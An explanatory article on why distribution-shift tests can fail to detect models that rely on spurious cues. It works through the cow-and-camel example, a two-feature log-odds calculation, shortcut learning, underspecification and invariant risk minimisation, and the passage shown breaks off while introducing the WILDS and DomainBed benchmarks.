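# Why distribution-shift tests can miss models that reason from the wrong evidence

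## What a distribution-shift test measures, and what counts as wrong evidence

A distribution-shift test measures how accurate a machine-learning model remains on data that differ systematically from its training data. Developers run such tests because a model in use soon receives inputs unlike its training examples, such as scans from another hospital, photographs from another country, or sentences in another style. Many researchers also treat a good score as evidence that the model uses the features that really determine the answer. They reason that a model must use those features to stay accurate in new conditions, but this reasoning can be wrong, depending on what changed between the training and test data.

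Ordinary training begins with a collection of examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with a correct answer, called the label. An algorithm adjusts the model to minimise its average error on these training data, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer usually sets aside a random portion of the collection as a held-out test. Accuracy on that portion, or on any fresh data of the same kind, is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. It shows whether the model learned something general or only memorised its examples. But a random split gives both portions the same regularities, including accidental ones, so a model can rely on an accidental regularity without losing accuracy on the held-out test.

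*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as any difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, written P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). Blurrier test photographs meet this definition, and so does a test set with a higher proportion of camels than the training set. Accuracy on the shifted data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and it means little unless the reader knows which shift was tested.

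Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that when a model scores well on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, researchers typically assume that it has found a good solution and does not rely on spurious features. Their own experiments show how much the result can depend on the choice of test set. They fine-tuned language models on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must judge how one sentence bears logically on the other, and tested them on seven other sets. OPT 30B, a model that Meta released in 2022, scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, a similar set with more varied texts. On PAWS, whose paired sentences share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored 49.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who tested the model only on MNLI would have passed it. The fine-tuning used just 128 examples, and the PAWS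 score does not identify what the model relied on, but it does show that a good result on one OOD test set does not guarantee a good result on another.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

A widely used example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A developer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier achieves low training error with a simple rule that labels green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but then it misclassifies cows photographed at the beach.

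In this example, the animal's shape is the core feature, the part of the input that justifies the answer. The ground is a spurious cue (or just "cue"), which predicts the answer in the training data but does not justify it. A cow on sand is a conflict case, an input where the cue and the core feature point to different answers.

The story comes from a real demonstration, which later papers sometimes misreport. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its top five labels included water and beach but no animal. For the other seaside photograph, the closest label was "mammal". They did not train a cow-and-camel classifier, although *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits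 them with one.

Suppose the developer tests the classifier on new photographs of cows, with different breeds, meadows and weather. The test measures whether the model still labels photographs correctly when the breed and light are unfamiliar. It can't show whether the model relies on the grass, because a model that responds only to green ground and a model that responds only to shape will both label every photograph "cow". The two models would label a photograph of a cow on sand differently.

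Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sources of photographs. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the second, 90% do. Suppose that camels stand on sand in the same proportions and that two classifiers are trained on the first source. One uses only shape and never makes a mistake, while the other uses only the ground.

| Test photographs | Animals on their usual ground | Accuracy using shape only | Accuracy using ground only |
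|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh ones from the first source | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Ones from the second source | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Ground unrelated to the animal | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Ground swapped throughout | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, the data have shifted, yet the classifier that looks only at the ground improves. In practice, a developer would not spot the problem from its 90% score, because no real shape classifier is perfect and there would be no column of 100s to compare with. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe such data as four groups, with cows on grass and camels on sand in the majority, and cows on sand and camels on grass in the minority. The two classifiers differ only on the minority groups, so their scores will be close on a test set with few such examples.

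Conflict cases can test counting as well as reliance on scenery. A picture of an ordinary dog cannot show whether a model counted the legs or just gave the number that dogs usually have. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) therefore tests vision-language models, which take images and text together, on generated pictures of 91 familiar animals, each with an extra leg. *CounterCount* (2026) applies the same idea to features such as ears and wheels. The underlying problem in the image classifiers of 2018 also persists in newer models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a benchmark of questions about images, even the strongest of 15 large vision-language models often relied on spurious correlations.

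A fall in accuracy can also have more than one cause. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the CounterAnimal data set as real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their usual habitat and some out of it, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, did markedly worse on the unusual backgrounds. Reliance on the background, as with the cow on the beach, may explain part of the drop but not all of it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap remained after its researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and cropped to the animal.

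Beery and colleagues had found something similar in their main experiment, which used automatic wildlife cameras. Their classifier's error rose from 19.1% at familiar camera locations to 41.0% at new ones. Training and testing on images cropped to the animal lowered these figures to 8.1% and 19.6%, but error was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The wider scene therefore explained only part of the increase in error.

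### What the output depends on

A model reasons from the wrong evidence if its output depends on the wrong parts of the input, meaning that changing those parts would change the output. To test whether an image classifier relies on the ground to recognize a cow, one can replace the grass under the cow with sand, then replace the cow with a camel on the original grass. If the classifier no longer answers "cow" in the first case but still does in the second, it relies on the ground, however accurate it is on average. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call comparisons of this kind contrastive evaluations. They distinguish them from tests of average accuracy on shifted data, where averaging can hide this dependence.

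The claim that a model reasons from the wrong evidence is about which parts of the input affect its answer, not about how the model explains itself in writing. An image classifier writes no explanation. A chatbot may say that it recognised the horns and the udder, but the way to find out whether this is true is to alter the horns or the pasture and see whether the answer changes.

The training data alone also can't show that a model relies on the wrong evidence. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label in the data from those that a trained model exploits, which may be only some of them. A developer who finds that nine in ten cows in the training images stand on grass still has to check whether the model uses the grass to identify cows.

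Whether shape or grass is the proper basis for the answer is a human judgement that depends on what people want the classifier for, not on anything in the photographs. Someone who wanted to map pasture from holiday photos would not object to a model that relied on the ground.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Two broad kinds of shift affect cues differently. A correlation shift changes how strongly a cue goes with the label. For example, cows might stand mostly on grass in the training data but mostly on sand in the new data. A diversity shift adds kinds of input that the training data lacked, such as cartoon cows or cows in snow.

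*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. Both concern features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two data sets, and correlation shift from features that occur in both but relate differently to the label. The paper estimates each on a scale from 0 to 1 for a range of existing benchmarks. PACS, which tests models on a style of picture absent from training, showed almost only diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green whose colour predicts the label one way in training and the opposite way in testing, showed correlation shift. Although ImageNet-V2, a re-collection of the ImageNet photographs, looks much like the original, it also showed a fair amount of correlation shift.

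A correlation shift that weakens or reverses the cue creates conflict cases, so a model that relies on the cue is more likely to make errors. A shift that strengthens the cue has the opposite effect, as in the second row of the table. Diversity shifts are harder to interpret because they may keep the cue or remove it. Cartoon cows in cartoon meadows are new to the model, but it can still use the green background. Cows in snow are also new, but without the green, a model that depended on it must use something else.

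Even real success under a diversity shift can therefore leave open whether a model relies on the right evidence. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of 40 tables of numerical data, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing regions. Their model, which adds up smooth curves, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method that combines decision trees. This shows how well a model extends a learned pattern into a gap. The study covered only diversity shift, so it did not test what happens when a misleading column no longer predicts the outcome.

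### Shortcut learning and underspecification

The worry is old and has many names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these cases under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions.

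Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

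At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No held-out test can distinguish these rules. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a test with objects of random size would expose a network that counts pixels. But a network that relies on position, which is also the wrong feature, would pass this genuine OOD test if the stars and moons stayed in the same corners as in training. Geirhos and colleagues state the general principle that a model generalises only if the features it selected are still present after the shift. This principle applies even when the model has selected the wrong features.

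If shortcuts are defined by their failure, whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the test. A rule based on position would be a shortcut under one test and a sound solution under another, even in the same network. Defining wrong evidence as evidence that doesn't justify the answer avoids this problem. It also allows a cue to count as wrong evidence even if it keeps producing correct answers when the distribution shifts.

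Training sometimes settles on the cue because it carries information that the rest of the input lacks. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The marks reflected medical judgement that the picture alone might not supply, so the most accurate model for those data had to use them. D'Amour and colleagues themselves study a different situation, which they call underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well and nothing in the training procedure selects among them.

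Researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points, revealing differences between the copies that the original test had not shown.

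Their language experiment examines more directly which evidence models use. They made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, and all the versions matched human judgements about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). They then measured whether each version judged "a doctor is walking" to be more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this across professions. The correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession was only 0.3 in some versions but reached 0.7 in others. So models with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in how much they relied on gender. Finding such differences is informative, but finding none would prove less, because every version might have settled on the same cue.

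The same ambiguity occurs in current robot controllers. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training data contained two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so a model could identify the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Their in-distribution test kept these pairings, while their out-of-distribution test combined the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. They counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, which distinguishes following the viewpoint from executing the movements badly. Some models often attempted that task and others never did, although all had learned from the same demonstrations.

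If Gerigk and colleagues had changed the lighting instead and kept a separate camera angle for each task, a robot that ignored its instructions could still have succeeded. That test would have counted as out-of-distribution, just like the one they ran. So a test can be out-of-distribution without distinguishing a model that relies on the cue from one that relies on the core feature.

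## When a shift can reveal the cue: theory

A test exposes a model that relies on a cue only if the cue has weakened enough in the test data. A calculation with two features shows how much it has to weaken.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose half of all photographs show cows and half show camels. Many are blurry, so the animal's shape indicates the right animal only 85% of the time, in both training and test data. The ground indicates the right animal 95% of the time in the training data and a proportion p of the time in the test data. Suppose also that the two features are independent given the label, so for each animal, a misleading shape is equally common on usual and unusual ground.

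In 10,000 training photographs, both features will be right in about 8,075 and both wrong in about 75. They disagree in the other 1,850, with the ground right in 1,425 and the shape right in 425. A classifier therefore makes the fewest training errors if it follows the ground whenever the two disagree.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "cow" to the probability of "camel". Each feature adds a fixed amount if it points to a cow and subtracts the same amount if it points to a camel. The amount is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for the ground and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for the shape. When something shaped like a camel stands on grass, the total is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, which is positive, so the best answer is "cow", with a probability of 77%. When both features point to a cow, the probability is 99%. Because the amount for the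 ground is larger, the best classifier always predicts the animal that the ground points to, and the shape changes only its confidence.

The best possible classifier for the training data thus gives the same answers as one that looks only at the ground. More training data of the same kind would not change this, because the ground predicts the label better than the shape does in such data. On the test data, a classifier that follows the ground is right on a proportion p of the examples, and one that follows the shape is right on 85%.

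| p: how often the ground is right in the test | Ground classifier | Shape classifier | Photographs where the two disagree | Ground right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 85% | 18.5% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 85% | 22% | 61% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 85% | 25.5% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 85% | 78% | 2% |

At p = 0.90 the ground misleads twice as often as it did in training, yet the ground classifier scores five points more than the shape classifier. A developer choosing between them on this test would pick the ground classifier, which ignores the animal. At p = 0.85 the scores are equal, although the classifiers give different answers on a quarter of the photographs. The ground classifier does worse only when p is below 0.85. At p = 0.84 the gap is one point, which a test on 1,000 photographs could easily miss.

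The developer could instead look at how much each score changes between training and test. At p = 0.90, the ground classifier loses five points and the shape classifier loses none. This difference distinguishes the two classifiers, but only because the example assumes that shapes are equally easy to read in both data sets.

In the last row, where the ground is right only 10% of the time, a classifier that always gave the opposite answer to the ground would score 90% and beat the shape classifier. Using shape is therefore not the best policy for every data set, but it has the advantage that the score does not depend on p, which the developer may not know in advance.

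Real training results can match this arithmetic closely. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained models to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's form matched the label 75% of the time. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another of the same size, and 10% in the test set. Across both training sets, colour matched the label 85% of the time, so its log-odds (1.73) exceeded those of the form (1.10). The best rule for the training data was therefore to follow the colour, which should give a test score of 10%, and a model trained in the ordinary way scored 9.94%.

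Models can also rely partly on a cue. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar simulation, in which a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

In that 2026 paper, colour matched the label 98% of the time in the most extreme training data and 2% of the time in the test data. A model trained in the ordinary way scored about 14% on the test. Following colour alone would have given 2%, so the model probably relied partly on shape.

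### What makes a test well-specified

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks cannot measure reliance on spurious correlations, because their shifts do not change those correlations in a way that matters much for OOD accuracy. A test is well-specified for this purpose if the best predictor for the training data does worse on the test than the best predictor that uses only core features. In the worked example, these two predictors are the ground classifier and the shape classifier, so the test is well-specified when p is below 0.85.

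The definition compares two ideal predictors, so it describes the test rather than any particular model. It is also hard to apply directly, because a developer would have to know which features are core and build the best predictor that uses only those. A developer who could do that would have little need for the test.

According to the related paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is a reliable guide when the non-causal correlation either reverses in the new data or has a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio compares how much the cue varies with the label to how much it varies for other reasons. In the worked example, the ground's link to the animal reverses when p falls below 0.50, but the test is well-specified at any value below 0.85, where the link is weaker.

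The harder the core feature is to read, the further the cue must weaken before the test is well-specified. If a shape classifier were right 93% of the time, it would outscore the ground classifier once the ground's reliability fell from 95% to 92%. If the shape classifier were right only 60% of the time, the ground's reliability could fall to 65% and the ground classifier would still score higher.

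Salaudeen and colleagues also derive a warning sign that researchers can check without knowing the core features. Researchers often test many models on the same two data sets and find that those with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues report that most leading benchmarks show this strong positive correlation, which should not appear under their conditions for a reliable test.

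The worked example helps to explain the connection. Imagine a set of models, each of which follows the ground in a proportion λ of photographs and the shape in the rest. Their accuracies are:

- ID accuracy = 0.85 + 0.10λ
- OOD accuracy = 0.85 + (p − 0.85)λ

Models that use the ground more always have higher ID accuracy. Their OOD accuracy is also higher if p is above 0.85, but lower if p is below 0.85. For example, a model with λ = 0.5 has an ID accuracy of 90%, and its OOD accuracy is 87.5% when p = 0.90 and 47.5% when p = 0.10. So if OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy across these models, using the ground still raises OOD accuracy.

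But models also differ in how well they read shapes. Among models that ignore the ground, those that read shapes better score higher on both data sets, and the scores lie on a perfect upward line even when p = 0.10. If a collection also includes models that use the ground, all the scores fall on one straight line only when p = 0.95, meaning that the cue has not changed. A looser upward trend is harder to interpret, because it may arise from differences in how well the models read shapes.

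### When every available population keeps the cue

A test can expose the ground classifier only if it includes conflict cases. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider a case where no such input ever turns up. They write about scientists who use AI models to learn how nature works, and their example is the positioning of patients in X-rays, but the argument applies to accuracy tests in general:

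1. An accuracy test runs a model on some data and records how closely its predictions match the outcomes. The result contains nothing else.
2. Suppose that a cue and the core feature track the label identically in every population available for testing.
3. A model that uses the cue and a model that uses the core feature will then make the same predictions on all of those data.
4. Identical predictions produce identical test records, so no check based on those records can tell the two models apart.
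5. Suppose that researchers add another population. If the features disagree there, the test exposes the cue, but then the cue was not of the kind described in step 2. If the features agree, the new record is no more informative than the old ones.
6. Adding populations therefore removes the cues that happen to break and leaves the others in place.

A single input on which the features disagree would show which one the model uses. Collecting more data won't supply such an input, so researchers have to create or seek one deliberately. Oh and Jin suggest either altering an input to change the core feature while holding the cue fixed, or finding a population where there are independent grounds to expect the link between the two to break. With cows and camels, a researcher might paste a camel into a meadow, or photograph both animals in a zoo that keeps them on the same concrete.

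Both methods require subject knowledge that accuracy records do not contain. The researcher has to know either which edits change the animal and which change only its surroundings, or how zoos house their animals.

The zoo is an awkward example for step 2, because it is a population researchers can test and the link breaks there. The argument makes sense if the "available" populations are those researchers would collect without looking for a break. Its practical lesson is then about how to choose test data, since deliberately looking for a break can succeed where collecting more of the usual data would not.

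Step 2 is also a strong assumption because it requires the two features to agree on every input, whereas most cues have only a steady correlation with the label. In the worked example, the ground could be right 95% of the time in every population and still disagree with the shape in 18.5% of photographs, so the two classifiers would have different records. Even Oh and Jin's X-ray example seems to involve only a steady correlation, since the evidence they cite is that positioning kept a consistent relationship with the diagnosis across two data sets.

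When a cue is steady but imperfect, the collected data already contain the deciding cases. A researcher can find them by sorting the photographs by ground, but only after suspecting that the ground matters. Subject knowledge is therefore still necessary, though for a different reason than in the strict argument.

Experiments support the claim that the choice of populations matters more than their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) describes tests on coloured digits in which the link between colour and label was strong in two data sets and reversed in a third. Standard training methods were highly accurate on the first two and did poorly on the third. Adding a fourth data set with a weaker link in the usual direction left the worst score far from the median. Adding one with a reversed link instead brought the worst and median scores much closer together.

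Adding training data can even strengthen a cue. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors of synthetic speech. In a widely used training set, real and fake recordings had different silent stretches, so a detector could use silence as a cue. When the researchers added training data from a newer collection, silence distinguished real from fake recordings even more strongly. The makers of that collection had trimmed the silences from its test recordings but not from its training recordings.

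### Why comparing training sets may not remove the cue

Some training methods compare several data sets, called environments, to keep models from relying on cues. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with their cow-and-camel example, looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. The hope is that cues will vary between environments while core features stay the same.

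Deng and Jia prove that this can fail for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Their theorem mainly requires that a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly by the cue alone across all the training environments, and that the cue has lower entropy than the core feature, which roughly means that it takes fewer or more predictable values. Under these conditions, ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and two variants that favour low-entropy features all fail to find the best predictor for the new environments. The theorem also assumes that the core features separate the labels (apart from random label noise) and that their values in the new environments lie within the range seen in training, so unfamiliar core features do not cause the failure.

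One of their examples uses a core feature that can be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign determines the label. The cue is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label in both. In the test environment, the cue's sign is reversed. A classifier that uses only the cue makes no errors in either training environment and is wrong every time in the test. The cue changes only in size between the training environments, so the change gives the training method no basis for rejecting the cue.

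Deng and Jia argue that the separation condition is easy to meet when a cue has many dimensions, as image backgrounds do. With only a few environments, such a cue takes too few distinct values to prevent a linear classifier from separating them by label.

Preferring simple rules would not solve the problem either. Dimitriadis and colleagues, in their study of missing data regions, note that a more complex function could be indistinguishable from the true one over the whole population, but they presume that model selection will avoid it. That is reasonable when the wrong function is more complex, but the rule "green means cow" is simpler than any description of a cow's shape.

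Deng and Jia's solution uses outside information. Their method identifies the features that a trained model uses, sets them to opposite extremes while holding everything else fixed, and obtains the correct label for each altered example, usually from a person. If both examples have the same correct label, the features cannot determine it, so the method discards them and trains again. On the coloured digits, this raised test accuracy from 9.94% to 60.03%, compared with 20.39% for invariant risk minimisation. A classifier that used only the digit's form could have reached about 75%.

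### Is a cue that always works still the wrong evidence?

One can object that a cue is not spurious if it holds in every population. Salaudeen and colleagues themselves define spurious correlations as unstable statistical associations, and this one would be stable. A model that used the cue would remain accurate, so it is unclear what would be gained by making the model use something else.

Part of the disagreement is about what "spurious" means. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in statistics and most sciences, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, whether or not it is stable. Its example is tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not directly change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is also very dependable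 because the moon's phases will continue.

Measuring correlations in the data cannot show which ones are spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a simple model of language to show that a word can correlate with a label even though changing the word would leave the label the same. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. For instance, "not" can turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, yet it might be equally common in both kinds. Eisenstein concludes that identifying which correlations threaten a model's reliability requires domain knowledge.

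The practical side of the objection is harder to dismiss. Oh and Jin accept that people can be justified in believing a model's predictions without knowing how it makes them, if the model reliably tracks the outcome. If someone only wanted to sort photographs and could be sure that cows would always stand on grass, they would have little reason to replace the ground classifier.

However, tests show only that the cue predicted the right answer in the populations tested, and it may stop doing so when people start using the model. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. Archives from many hospitals could show the same link, because doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with tubes. But the model would be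 most useful for patients who have not yet been diagnosed, and they have no tube. Anyone who knew what the tube was for could have predicted this problem without testing the model at another hospital.

It therefore helps to ask why a cue is linked to a label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes two mechanisms. In confounding, an unobserved cause affects both the cue and the label, as when a region's climate determines which animals live there and what the ground looks like. In selection, the link arises from how examples enter the data, as when a picture editor keeps only photographs of animals in typical surroundings. The link due to climate may break when farmers move camels to a wetter country, and the one due to the editor may break as soon as someone uses photographs the editor did not choose.

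Another reply is that a mostly reliable cue can fail the same group every time. In 1,000 photographs with p = 0.95, the ground classifier makes 50 errors and the shape classifier makes about 150. But the ground classifier misclassifies all 50 animals that stand on unusual ground, while the shape classifier would get about 42 of them right. If the photographs were patients, the ground classifier would do better on average but be wrong about every patient in one group, even if p never changed. This reply doesn't apply to a cue that is always right, since no such group would exist.

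A third reason matters to scientists in particular. Oh and Jin point out that researchers often want a model to reveal the mechanism behind an outcome, and accurate prediction cannot establish that it does. They imagine two models that agree with nature on every possible input, although only the first has an internal structure like nature's. Both have perfect accuracy, so their scores cannot distinguish them, but an accurate account of what each model computes would describe nature's structure only for the first. A scientist could therefore mistake a cue for a cause even if the cue never failed.

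The objection therefore succeeds for someone who needs only predictions, has good reason to expect the cue to keep working, and can accept which cases the model gets wrong. That reason has to come from knowing why the cue predicts the outcome, because past accuracy would look the same even if the cue were about to fail.

### When accuracy falls for another reason

It is also a mistake to infer from a drop in accuracy that a model relies on a cue, because a shift can make the core feature harder to read. The worked example excluded this possibility by fixing the shape's reliability at 85%. If fog in the test photographs reduced that figure to 70% while the ground was still right 95% of the time, the shape classifier would lose 15 points despite using the right evidence. The ground classifier would lose nothing and would look more robust.

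Fog also makes it harder to detect reliance on the ground, so a more difficult test can be worse at exposing a cue. The ground classifier now does worse than the shape classifier only if p is below 0.70. At p = 0.75, the cue has weakened a lot, but the ground classifier still leads by five points.

Rubio and colleagues make this distinction for synthetic speech. A detector should learn the traces that are inherent to speech synthesis. Other traces, such as unnatural silences, come from incidental choices in preparing the recordings. Telephone lines and audio compression alter real and fake recordings alike. A change in the telephone line can lower almost any detector's accuracy, so the drop doesn't imply that the detector learned the wrong features. Reliance on silence is a separate problem, and they treat the resulting fall in accuracy as a symptom of that problem, not its definition.

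Standard benchmarks can produce the same ambiguity. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that in many tests on new domains, such as new styles of picture, the style does not correlate with the label. It adds that accuracy may then fall because familiar style features are missing, even though the model had not relied on any particular spurious feature.

A model may or may not rely on the cue, and its accuracy may hold or fall, which gives four combinations:

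| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the ground** | The animals stand on their usual ground, and the model keeps its 95%. | Ground and animal are unrelated, and the model drops from 95% to 50%. |
| **Model relies on the shape** | The animals stand on different ground but are as easy to see, and the model keeps its 85%. | Fog hides the animals' outlines, and the model drops from 85% to 70%. |

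A score places a model in one of the two columns, but a tester has to know what changed to identify the row. A fall in accuracy points to reliance on the ground if only the link between ground and animal weakened, but it is not evidence either way if only the visibility changed.

Rubio and colleagues tried to isolate the cue by adding four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of each recording, which should leave the traces of synthesis intact. For one detector, this raised a weighted measure of its errors by 43 to 66 times the original value, which was very low. Reliance on silence is a plausible explanation, but the added stretches were much longer than the silences in training, so unfamiliarity may have contributed. The detectors were built for about four seconds of audio, so padding at the start could also have displaced much of the speech.

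When several things change at once, their effects can cancel. Suppose a model classifies half of the photographs by the ground and the other half by shape, and scores 90% on data like its training data. The test photographs are sharper, which makes shape right 95% of the time, but the ground is now right only 85% of the time. The model still scores 90%, although relying on the ground now lowers its score by five points compared with using shape alone.

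## Benchmarks of collected shifts: what WILDS and DomainBed change

The worked example gave the cue's reliability in the test data as a number, p. Researchers who test real models rarely know p. They gather data from several hospitals, countries or image styles, train on some and test on the rest, and any cue may weaken a lot, a little or not at all. Two standard collections of such data are WILDS, which gathers shifts that arise when people deploy models, and DomainBed, which compares training methods.

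### How WILDS is built

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets. Every example has an input, a label and a domain, which records where the example came from. Koh and colleagues treat each data set as a mixture of domains, each with its own fixed distribution P_d. The training and test data mix these domains in different proportions q_d, so that P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d. Sometimes the test domains are absent from training. In other cases training and test share the same domains in different proportions, and the score is usually the model's result on its worst domain.

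Three of the data sets, with the results of ordinary training (ERM), are:

| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 455,954 patches of lymph-node tissue | 203,029 photographs from wildlife cameras | 523,846 satellite images |
| Label | Tumour or no tumour | One of 182 species | One of 62 kinds of building or land use |
| Domains | 5 hospitals | 323 cameras | 16 years and 5 world regions |
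| Test data | A hospital absent from training | Cameras absent from training | Images from 2016 onwards |
| Measure | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy in the worst region |
| ID result | 93.2 | 47.0 | 48.6 |
| OOD result | 70.3 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

The patches in Camelyon17 come from patients who may have breast cancer that has spread. Half of the patches show tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Hospitals dye their tissue slides differently, and earlier work suggests that this is the main difference between hospitals in data of this kind. Results at the new hospital varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

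iWildCam continues the work of Beery and colleagues on wildlife cameras. More than 200 of its cameras supply training photographs. Macro F1 is an average over species of a score that penalises both missed animals and false alarms, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. New cameras differ from old ones in light, colour, angle, background and vegetation, and also in how often each species walks past.

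FMoW combines a shift in time with a shift in region. Models train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards, and the years between are used to choose settings. The score is accuracy in the worst of the five regions. One model was right on 55.3% of the later images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Koh and colleagues report that the difference between regions appeared only when the years changed as well.

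### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

The new hospital's slides might be harder to read, like the animals in fog. Koh and colleagues discuss this problem using their data set of wheat fields, where ears of wheat are harder to pick out in regions where farmers plant more densely. They prefer to compare two models on the same test images, one trained only on the training domains and one trained on a mixture that includes some data from the test domains. If the second model does much better, the test images can't be too hard in themselves.

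FMoW's figures come from this kind of comparison, so its 16-point gap is not due to harder images. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues compared results at old and new cameras, reasoning that a random split of so many cameras should make the two groups about equally hard. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and its ID figure comes from new patches from the training hospitals, so some of its 23-point gap could reflect harder slides.

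Even the better comparison doesn't show which feature is responsible. A model trained on some recent satellite images could score higher because it has learned what new schools and shopping malls look like, which is core information, or because it has learned which surroundings now go with them, which may be a cue. A low score on Camelyon17 is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have learned that a certain shade went with tumours in the training hospitals, or it may rightly look at the cells but read them badly in unfamiliar colours.

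A low score in one domain may not come from the shift. Koh and colleagues used New York police records to test models that predicted whether pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so Koh and colleagues attribute them to noisier data, perhaps caused by biased policing.

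WILDS admits only shifts that substantially lower the accuracy of standard models, so it leaves out this data set, along with several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews that caused only modest drops. This rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to expose models that fail in use, but it also tends to exclude shifts under which a cue still predicts the label. A benchmark builder might well have discarded the worked example's shift to p = 0.90 as too mild, although the ground classifier ignored the animal. WILDS therefore can't show how often a model keeps its accuracy in a new place while relying on the wrong evidence.

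### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

Invariant risk minimisation is one of many methods meant to make models ignore whatever varies between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noticed that researchers tested these methods under different conditions, and built DomainBed to compare them fairly. Its first version had nine methods and seven sets of images:

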